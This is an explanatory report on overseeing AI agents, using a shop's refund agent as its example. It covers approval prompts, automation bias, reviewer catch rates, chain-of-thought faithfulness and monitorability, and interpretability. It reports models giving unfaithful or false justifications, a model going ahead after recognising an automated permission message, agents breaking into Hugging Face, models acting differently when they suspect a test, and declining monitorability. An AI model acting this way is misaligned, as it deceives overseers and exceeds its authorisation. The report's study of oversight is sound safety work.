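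| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, for users with around 10 sessions | About 9%, for more experienced users |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87%, on the simplest tasks | 67%, on complex tasks |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. The first two rows come from Claude Code, and the third comes from customers' software.

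Anthropic infers that as users gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some users may have changed the setting once they found it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

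More interruptions don't necessarily mean users catch more mistakes. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic didn't measure how many errors users missed in the 91% of turns they left alone, which is what a company would most need to know.

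The agent also limits its own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. Anthropic counts these stops as a form of oversight. Claude may stop at the wrong moments, as Anthropic concedes, and it has no reason to ask when it is confident but wrong.

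Across the customers' software, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample of Claude's judgments, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The figures for human involvement are therefore upper bounds, and the gap between simple and complex tasks could be wider or narrower than 20 points. Claude also couldn't tell whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later, or whether an action was real or part of a test.

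The 0.8% is a share of calls, not of agents, and amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times in one job, so the share could be much higher for an agent that sends emails or pays invoices.

### Whether a person should approve every action

From these results, Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action. It argues that such rules would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that what matters is whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because customers will use its agents more if they don't have to approve each step. Microsoft and Perplexity, which also sell agents, have made similar points to the US government, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. But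 IMDA, which doesn't sell agents, agrees that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents more closely, judging their actions while they work. Agents' mistakes can be serious or irreversible, and people don't reliably catch them by looking at the finished work. Testing before launch can't cover everything either, because nobody can list all the sequences of actions a flexible agent might take.

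Monitoring is a weak safeguard when an action is fast and irreversible. Someone watching PocketOS's agent would have had nine seconds to understand what was happening and stop it. The researcher whose agent was deleting her emails was watching and couldn't stop it. Anthropic's evidence also comes mainly from programmers, who can test code before releasing it. The company notes that supervision may shift more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

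The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic argues against requiring approval for every action, while most supporters of fixed approval points want approval only for the most consequential actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 0.8% are irreversible, a person would have to approve only eight a day, or 40 if the true share were five times as high. When Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

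People still disagree about who should choose the approval points. If each user chooses, the points fit the work, but a user in a hurry can remove them. If the company or a regulator fixes them, an auditor can check that they exist, though some will be in the wrong place. For a company with tiers, fixed approval points are safer in Tier 2, and users can have more freedom in Tier 1.

### Automation bias

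An approval point is worth little if automation bias leads people to approve whatever reaches them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-labelled suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. An approval screen adds this kind of effort if "approve" takes one click but "reject" opens a form.

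Anthropic has the most direct evidence on human approval of agents' actions. In a study it published in August 2026, 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

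Fatigue was part of the problem. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even the early rate was too low for shorter sessions to have made manual review reliable. Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little, since the testers caught only six commands that the check had allowed.

The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are at work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage. Anthropic also published the results to support the launch of the product that did better. The company's data from real use, where people approve 97% of prompts, can't show how careless people are because most of those prompts were probably safe.

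In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that are harder to see. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code that passed them despite a defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even though many felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. Reviewers have a much better chance of catching a silent error if the company's software makes it visible, for instance by flagging a refund that exceeds the order's price.

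Not every study finds strong automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four studies that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks. Three other studies of experts on realistic tasks did find bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared military cadets with the general public and found that both groups switched to wrong AI advice at rates below 10%.

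Expertise doesn't remove the problem, however. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. The size of the bias evidently depends on the people and the task, so the shop can't infer its own reviewers' catch rate from someone else's experiment.

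### Checking the reviewers

This catch rate is d in the formula for the invoice agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explains that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the reviewer can spot them and how well the available interventions work. Different measures capture different parts of error detection.

The override rate is the share of actions that reviewers reject or change. IMDA suggests tracking it because a low rate may mean that people approve everything. But it could also mean that the agent is good. If the invoice agent gets 2% of payments wrong and a conscientious clerk catches 60% of the errors, the clerk will override only 1.2% of payments. That clerk has a 30% chance of overriding none of the first 100, which is the same result as a clerk who never reads them. By 500 payments the chance is about 0.2%, so a clerk who still hasn't overridden anything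 has probably stopped checking, unless the agent has improved. A high rate doesn't prove that the clerk is reviewing well either, because the clerk might be rejecting correct payments.

Response time is useful mainly for spotting approvals that came too quickly for a real check. Nobody can check an invoice against a contract in two seconds. A longer time shows only that the request stayed open, and the clerk may not have been reviewing it. Faster review isn't necessarily worse, and reviewers' confidence is not good evidence of their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people given a better display of an agent's work found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

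Planting errors is the only one of these measures that tests d directly. The company occasionally inserts a payment it knows is wrong and counts how often clerks catch it. Software must block any planted payment that clerks approve. Anthropic kept its fakes from taking effect by changing only the text that testers saw. Small tests give rough estimates. If clerks catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%.

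The result also applies only to the kinds of error that the company plants. Clerks who catch every payment with an extra zero may still miss a genuine-looking invoice from a fake supplier, so the company should plant copies of past mistakes and include subtle ones. Clerks who start to expect planted errors may look harder than usual, which would make the test less accurate but might improve their reviewing.

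Workload limits address one cause of poor review, but they don't measure its quality. A company can cap how many requests one person handles in a day and send the rest to someone else or leave them on hold. It can't work out how many reviewers it needs from the agent's accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 1,000 tasks, at 50 careful reviews per person per day, the first would need about eight person-days of review and the second about six.

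None of these measures should count as evidence that the agent deserves more authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get through the work, and some systems use people's past approvals to decide what to allow in future. In such a system, a clerk who approved requests without reading them would train the software to stop asking for approval.

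Reviewers also need to be free to refuse. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that a company should name the person responsible and let them stop an action without penalty, because otherwise no one will. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the same point about speed targets. If the shop ranks its staff by refunds cleared per hour, checking each one carefully lowers a reviewer's ranking.

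If the catch rate stays low after all this, the company should stop relying on review for that action. In the invoice example, the agent saves $10 per payment, so clerks who catch only 13.6% of errors are worth using only if a review costs less than $1.36. If a review costs $5, the company would do better to let the agent pay small invoices alone and bar it from paying large ones.

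## Whether an agent's explanations are true to what it did

A careful reviewer can still approve a bad refund if the agent's explanation is misleading. Suppose a customer writes that a £35 kettle arrived cracked, attaches a photo, and adds that someone at the shop has already promised a refund. The agent reads the order, looks at the photo and proposes refunding £35 to the card used to pay. An employee has to approve refunds over £20. On the approval screen, the agent explains that the photo shows a crack and the kettle arrived on Tuesday, well within the return period.

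Both statements may be correct. But if the agent proposed the refund only because of the supposed promise, the reason it gave is unfaithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons match what produced the action. The employee would approve this refund without learning that the same sentence might also get a refund for an undamaged kettle.

### Four kinds of explanation

Companies use the word "explanation" for four different things, and each answers a different question about the kettle.

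The action record is a log of what the agent did, the data and tools it used, and the authority it had. The shop's software writes the log as requests pass between the model and the tools, so the log's accuracy doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. Here it would show an order lookup, an opened photo and a request for a £35 refund. The log can mislead anyone who assumes the agent acted on everything it opened. In the spa-booking tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents often didn't act on everything they had opened.

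Stated reasons are the agent's own account of its action. They include the reasoning text that many models write before acting, called the chain of thought, and the shorter explanation on the employee's screen. The model generates both the same way it generates any other text, which doesn't guarantee that they describe how it reached the decision. They can leave out the promise or present the crack as the deciding factor when it wasn't.

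Interpretability researchers analyse the numbers the model computes between reading the message and writing its answer. This gives evidence of which concepts were active while the model worked on the complaint. It might show that the model was processing the idea of a promise even though the word never appears in its reasoning. This evidence can mislead because it covers only part of the computation, and because an active concept may have had no effect on the refund.

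If a rule or model is simple enough to read, people can see from it what the system will do in a given case. The shop could write the return period into its payment software, which would then refuse any refund more than 30 days after delivery. The rule accurately explains those refusals because the software runs it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an extension of this idea by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into a program and a computer runs it. The program shows exactly how the computer got from the translated question to the answer, but the method fails on open-ended questions that can't be turned into code. A readable rule can also be applied to a false fact. For example, a model applying the rule "Refund if the kettle is cracked" could mistake a hair on the camera lens for a crack.

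Some simple models only imitate a complicated one. As Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the widely used methods LIME and SHAP learn a readable model that predicts how the real one behaves on inputs close to a particular case. For the kettle, such a stand-in might show that mentioning a promise makes a refund more likely. But the stand-in didn't make the decision, and its predictions may fail for a different sort of complaint. (Researchers also dispute whether organisations should use readable models in the first place.)

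### How researchers test faithfulness

The most common test inserts a hint that changes the answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. For the kettle, the shop would give the agent the complaint with and without the sentence about a promise. If the agent offers a replacement without the sentence and a refund with it, the sentence probably changed the decision, and faithful reasoning would mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of changed decisions whose reasoning mentions the hint. Decisions that stay the same don't count, because the hint may not have influenced them.

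An agent can also respond differently to identical requests by chance, so the shop should run each version several times. If the agent proposes a refund in 4 of 20 runs without the sentence and in 17 of 20 with it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Researchers can also alter the reasoning and see whether the action changes. They could stop the agent partway through its reasoning about the kettle, change "arrived on Tuesday" to "arrived last year" and let it continue. If it still proposes the refund, the delivery date probably wasn't affecting the decision. However, a capable model may also propose the refund because it noticed the planted mistake and corrected it.

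Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful. Each needs its own test:

| Problem | What it would mean for the kettle | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation: the model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it | The promise settles the refund, and the text about the crack comes afterwards | Insert a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
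| Scaffolding: the model needs to write in order to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | The text discusses the delivery date while the model works out something else | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning and check whether performance falls as expected |
| Hidden encoding: exact word choices carry information that a reader can't see | "Damaged" instead of "broken" affects the model's later steps in a way no employee would notice | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning and check whether performance falls |

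A good score on one test therefore doesn't rule out the other two problems. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from a set of tests, and they found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had done so by mid-October 2026.

Mayne and colleagues take a different approach, based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. One model makes a decision and explains it. A second model then predicts the first one's decision on a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

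(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer predicts 70% of the refund agent's decisions correctly without its explanations and 76% with them. The gain is 6 points out of a possible 30, so the score is 20%. A score of 100% would mean the explanations allow perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean they mislead the observer. The score is close to what the shop needs to know, because an employee who reads the reason for one refund also forms an expectation about how the agent will handle the next one.

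### What the tests have found

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported an early result that made many researchers doubt models' stated reasons. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so detail wasn't a sign of faithfulness.

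Training the models to get better results raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. In a further experiment described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Young reports that their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

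Young repeated the basic test on 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download), most of them newer than the two in the original study. The hints all pointed to wrong answers, claiming, for example, that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that it came from an answer key obtained without permission. In 35,856 runs with a hint, the models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models weren't reliably more faithful than smaller ones.

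Much of the apparent improvement on 25% and 39% may come from the test. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the newer study counted more responses as acknowledging a hint. The rate also depends on the grading method. A second method gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same responses, and for Qwen3.5-27B the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. A company therefore can't compare a faithfulness rate from one study with a rate from another.

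Differences between the hints in Young's study are more informative. The reasoning acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints about the stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those about the professor and 35.5% of those about the model's own earlier answer. A colleague's supposed promise is more like the professor or the earlier answer than the stolen key, so reasoning may tend to omit it.

Young also used keywords to compare how often the reasoning and the final answer mentioned the hint. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts did, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its final answers. Young concludes that models suppress the information, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, an employee who sees only the final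 message about the kettle is evidently missing a lot, so the shop should keep the full reasoning text whenever it is available. Developers sometimes provide only a summary, and Davies and Bearman acknowledge that developers have reasons to withhold the full text, such as preventing competitors from training models on it.

An explanation can leave out a hint and still be faithful. Exame describes a July 2026 paper by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. If the supposed promise made the agent look harder at the photo and find a real crack, the reason it gave would be incomplete but not false.

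The prediction test gives more favourable results. Mayne and colleagues applied it to 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped observers predict its decisions, with scores from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same decisions. This suggests a model has some information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

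Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observer models made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained the choice by citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered into the men. The tests used single yes-or-no decisions, so they don't show how well an agent can explain a task with dozens of steps.

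Developers' own tests of newer models show mixed results. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's latest models still produce unfaithful reasoning, though less than earlier ones on Anthropic's internal measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes health questions where information the testers added shifted the model's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On the same questions, Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than its predecessor's did. Stated reasons are therefore still not reliable enough for an employee to treat the text about the kettle as a true account of the decision.

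### Whether reasoning reveals enough to catch misconduct

Reasoning can be incomplete and still reveal misconduct. If the kettle agent writes "the photo shows no crack, but a refund will close the ticket faster," a monitor can flag the refund even if the text leaves out everything else that influenced the decision. Researchers call this weaker property monitorability, meaning that a reader, usually another model, can tell from the text whether the agent did something wrong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warns that this would miss some misconduct and that developers could easily lose the ability to do it through their design choices.

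Monitoring an agent's reasoning can reveal things that a record of its actions can't. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions usually look bad enough on their own for a monitor to flag them. But a record of a wrong refund looks much the same whether the agent misread the photo or ignored it. OpenAI's card describes simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Astra sometimes asked for permission, received only an automated message and went ahead. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the message as automated rather than mistaking it for a person's approval. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has also said that such monitoring would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but it wasn't running at the time.

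One way to measure monitorability is to grade the reasoning text itself. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a model score reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same answer. The leading models of the time did well. The researchers note that the scores reflect how models reason by default and don't show what would happen if a model tried to evade a monitor.

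OpenAI tests how well a monitor can answer questions about an agent's conduct, such as whether it cheated on a task, when the monitor sees the agent's reasoning, its actions or both. The score combines how often the monitor detects the behaviour with how often it correctly reports that nothing happened, so a monitor that flags everything doesn't score well. In these tests, monitors that can read the reasoning generally do much better than those that see only the actions, and longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

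In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models." Its reasoning tended to be shorter and to leave out evidence that a monitor needs. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the concern rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But the system card reports that monitorability also declined in tests where nobody told the model to hide anything.

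Models can also do more without writing any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, estimates that without written reasoning Astra can complete about half of tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, though the true length could be as short as 8 minutes or as long as an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of the post's tasks, many of which were puzzles. Still, an employee could settle the kettle complaint in a few minutes, so a model with that ability may not need to write anything about the promise to act on it.

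Models may become still harder to monitor through their written reasoning. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) find that better basic training and some changes to a model's architecture help it work without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase its control over what its reasoning contains. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though they call their two measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability itself. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind has also described its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than earlier models, although people can still read its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra itself than about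 other companies taking its reported design further, until nobody can follow a model's reasoning.

A monitor can miss more violations when it sees an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Exame reports a simulation by the AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of violations by another. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained the result or published the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The two models were closely related and may have had similar blind spots. The monitor may also have classed some violations as acceptable because the agent gave plausible reasons for them.

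That result conflicts with OpenAI's general finding that reasoning helps monitors, so a company should test its own monitor with and without the reasoning. The company could have the monitor check the actions alone, then check them again with the reasoning, and hold the refund if either check raises a concern. That would prevent a persuasive explanation from cancelling an earlier warning, though it would also cause more false alarms.

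Test results may not carry over to ordinary work either. Exame describes a November 2026 study in which OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. The models did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions OpenAI examined. If a model reasons differently when it suspects a test, the shop can't assume its reasoning about real customers will be as easy to monitor as it was in testing.

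### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability methods could detect the influence of the promise without relying on the agent's own account. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is disposed to write at a given moment, whether or not it ever writes them.

A model processes text in layers. At each point in the text, it holds a long list of numbers, h, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts the final numbers into a score for every word or part of a word it could write next. The lens applies that last step to an earlier layer. It does this in three stages:

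1. Researchers measure how a small change in h at the earlier layer would change the final numbers, both at that point in the text and at later ones.
2. They average this effect over 1,000 sample texts. The result is a table of numbers, J, which captures what h generally leads the model to write and not just its effect in one text.
3. They multiply J by the h from the text they are studying and convert the result into word scores in the usual way. The words with the highest scores are the reading.

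When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", though neither word was in the request or the answer. In other examples, the lens showed the model noticing a bug in code and recognising suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. It also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

These readings show what was active, but researchers need an experiment to find out whether it mattered. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed those concepts from the model's internal state, it sometimes behaved harmfully when it hadn't before. With the right access, they could run a similar experiment on the kettle case. If "promised" appeared while the agent read the complaint, they could remove that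 concept and see whether the agent still proposed a refund. If it didn't, that would be good evidence that the idea of a promise contributed to this decision.

The method can't fully explain the refund. It detects only concepts that fit into a single word or word fragment, and Gurnee and colleagues consider it approximate and incomplete even for the part of the model it is meant to capture. Most of what a model represents lies outside that part, including much of its automatic processing, and readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The words are also ambiguous. "Promised" could appear because the agent believed the customer or because it suspected a lie. If the word doesn't appear, the promise may still have influenced the decision.

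The shop also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which it doesn't have if it only exchanges text with a developer's service. It could use the lens on an open-weight model or ask the developer to investigate a serious incident. Interpretability isn't yet a practical way to explain everyday refunds. OpenAI lists monitoring a model's internal activity among the alternatives it is still investigating.

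### What each kind can prove

| Kind of explanation | What it can prove about the refund | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Action record | The agent opened the photo and requested £35 for the card that paid, provided the software logs every tool | That the photo affected the decision |
| Stated reasons | The agent gave this account, and the employee can check its claims about the crack and the delivery date | That nothing else affected the decision |
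| Evidence from inside the model | A particular concept was active and, if removing it changes the result, that it contributed | That no other concept contributed |
| Readable rule that the software runs | The shop can't refund this order after 30 days | That the delivery date in the order is correct |

An agent's stated reasons are much better evidence that something is wrong than that everything is fine. If the agent writes that it is ignoring the photo, the shop has good grounds to stop the refund and investigate, but the employee still has to look at the kettle when the agent writes a sensible paragraph about a crack. To find out whether a false promise can get a refund, the shop should send the agent the same complaint with and without the promise and compare the results, since that test doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

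## How much explanation to require before granting more authority

Even a true explanation is of little use if the employee who reads it still approves the same bad refunds. Before relying on the explanation rule, the shop needs to know whether explanations make people better at judging an agent's work.

### Experiments on explanations and judgement

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online and had each of them judge whether beer reviews were positive, do the same for book reviews, or answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. An AI suggested each answer. The researchers picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people (84% on the reviews, against 85% to 87% for people in pilot studies), so people would gain little by following it blindly. Some participants saw only the suggestion and the AI's confidence.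 Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

The explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's confidence got 89% right, and people who also saw the words behind its answer got 88%. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's suggestion whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception. Explaining the AI's answer there raised accuracy by 5% in cases where the AI was wrong, and most people could spot those errors unaided.

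Explanations did help in some of the experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). The 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, the screen also highlighted the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

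The highlighted route made no detectable difference in 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in 50 by 50 mazes. A maze that size is hard to solve by eye, but checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much easier. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

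Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For the kettle, a circle around the crack in the photo would make checking easier than deciding the case from scratch, but a paragraph about how credible the customer sounds would not. The maze experiments may overstate how useful explanations are in practice, because the highlighted route always exposed the AI's mistake, whereas an agent that proposes a refund because of a supposed promise may show the employee only the crack.

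*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them on decisions where a person had the final say. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

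The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In the same researchers' experiment with fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. An explanation may therefore do little to help an approver who couldn't have judged the refund without it.

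A follow-up covers generative AI, which agents run on. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That finding is exploratory, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small human checks. It is also compatible with what Bansal and colleagues found, because if the AI is usually right, people improve by accepting more of its suggestions, even if they get no better at spotting the wrong ones.

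### People who review agents' plans and logs

An agent's account of a long task is harder to check than a highlighted word. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on an agent that works through a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price, so it estimated one. Participants could read the agent's log, but only three of those six noticed the estimate.

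The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked statements to screenshots, and a checklist set out what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the checklist. These figures are only suggestive, because the tasks differed between formats. But several people who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

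The third study tested an improved checklist. Overall accuracy barely changed (73% without it, 77% with it), but among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that a column of green ticks may have contributed, because the display ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its log to have met it.

Other studies support this. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), some users didn't notice that an agent had chosen an itinerary that broke the task's requirements. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest flaws to detect in chains of reasoning, and that readers who missed a flaw trusted the model almost as much as readers who saw flawless reasoning. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people found long reasoning text repetitive and hard to follow, and resorted to checking facts elsewhere.

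Many people don't read an agent's reasoning. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped it or gave up because it took too long, and one said that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". In the accompanying survey, 70.1% of respondents said they pay more attention when the work is important or risky. This is a good reason to save detailed explanations for high-stakes actions.

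By contrast, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* that a model's explanations made people more accurate at evaluating its plans, with little effect on how much they trusted it. The study is preliminary and used formal planning problems, where a reader can check each step against fixed rules, so the finding would fit the maze results.

Better presentation may help too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) argues that showing people every action isn't enough for effective oversight and suggests grouping actions by goal instead of by time. But how people supervise an agent may do more to limit harm than what they read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which the choice of oversight strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they corrected them.

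### Whether explanation should be a condition at all

With evidence this mixed, some researchers would drop explanations of complex models altogether, though they disagree about what should replace them.

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues for replacing the complex model with one people can read. She argues that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, nobody would need the model. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the reader can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. She also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least when the data consist of well-defined facts. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short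 list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well.

This is a strong argument wherever a decision depends on a few recorded facts. If the shop can settle a late return by comparing the delivery date with a 30-day limit, it has no reason to have a language model make the decision and then generate an explanation. The argument is weaker for the agent as a whole, because nobody has a short list of rules for interpreting an angry email or a photo. But the shop can still divide the job so that the model extracts the facts, a readable rule determines the outcome, and an employee checks the facts.

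In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues for relying on tested performance. Doctors rightly prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it was effective. Medicine has also had convincing theories that turned out to be false. A patient is therefore better off with a system that has proved accurate for a particular use than with a less accurate one that offers a satisfying explanation.

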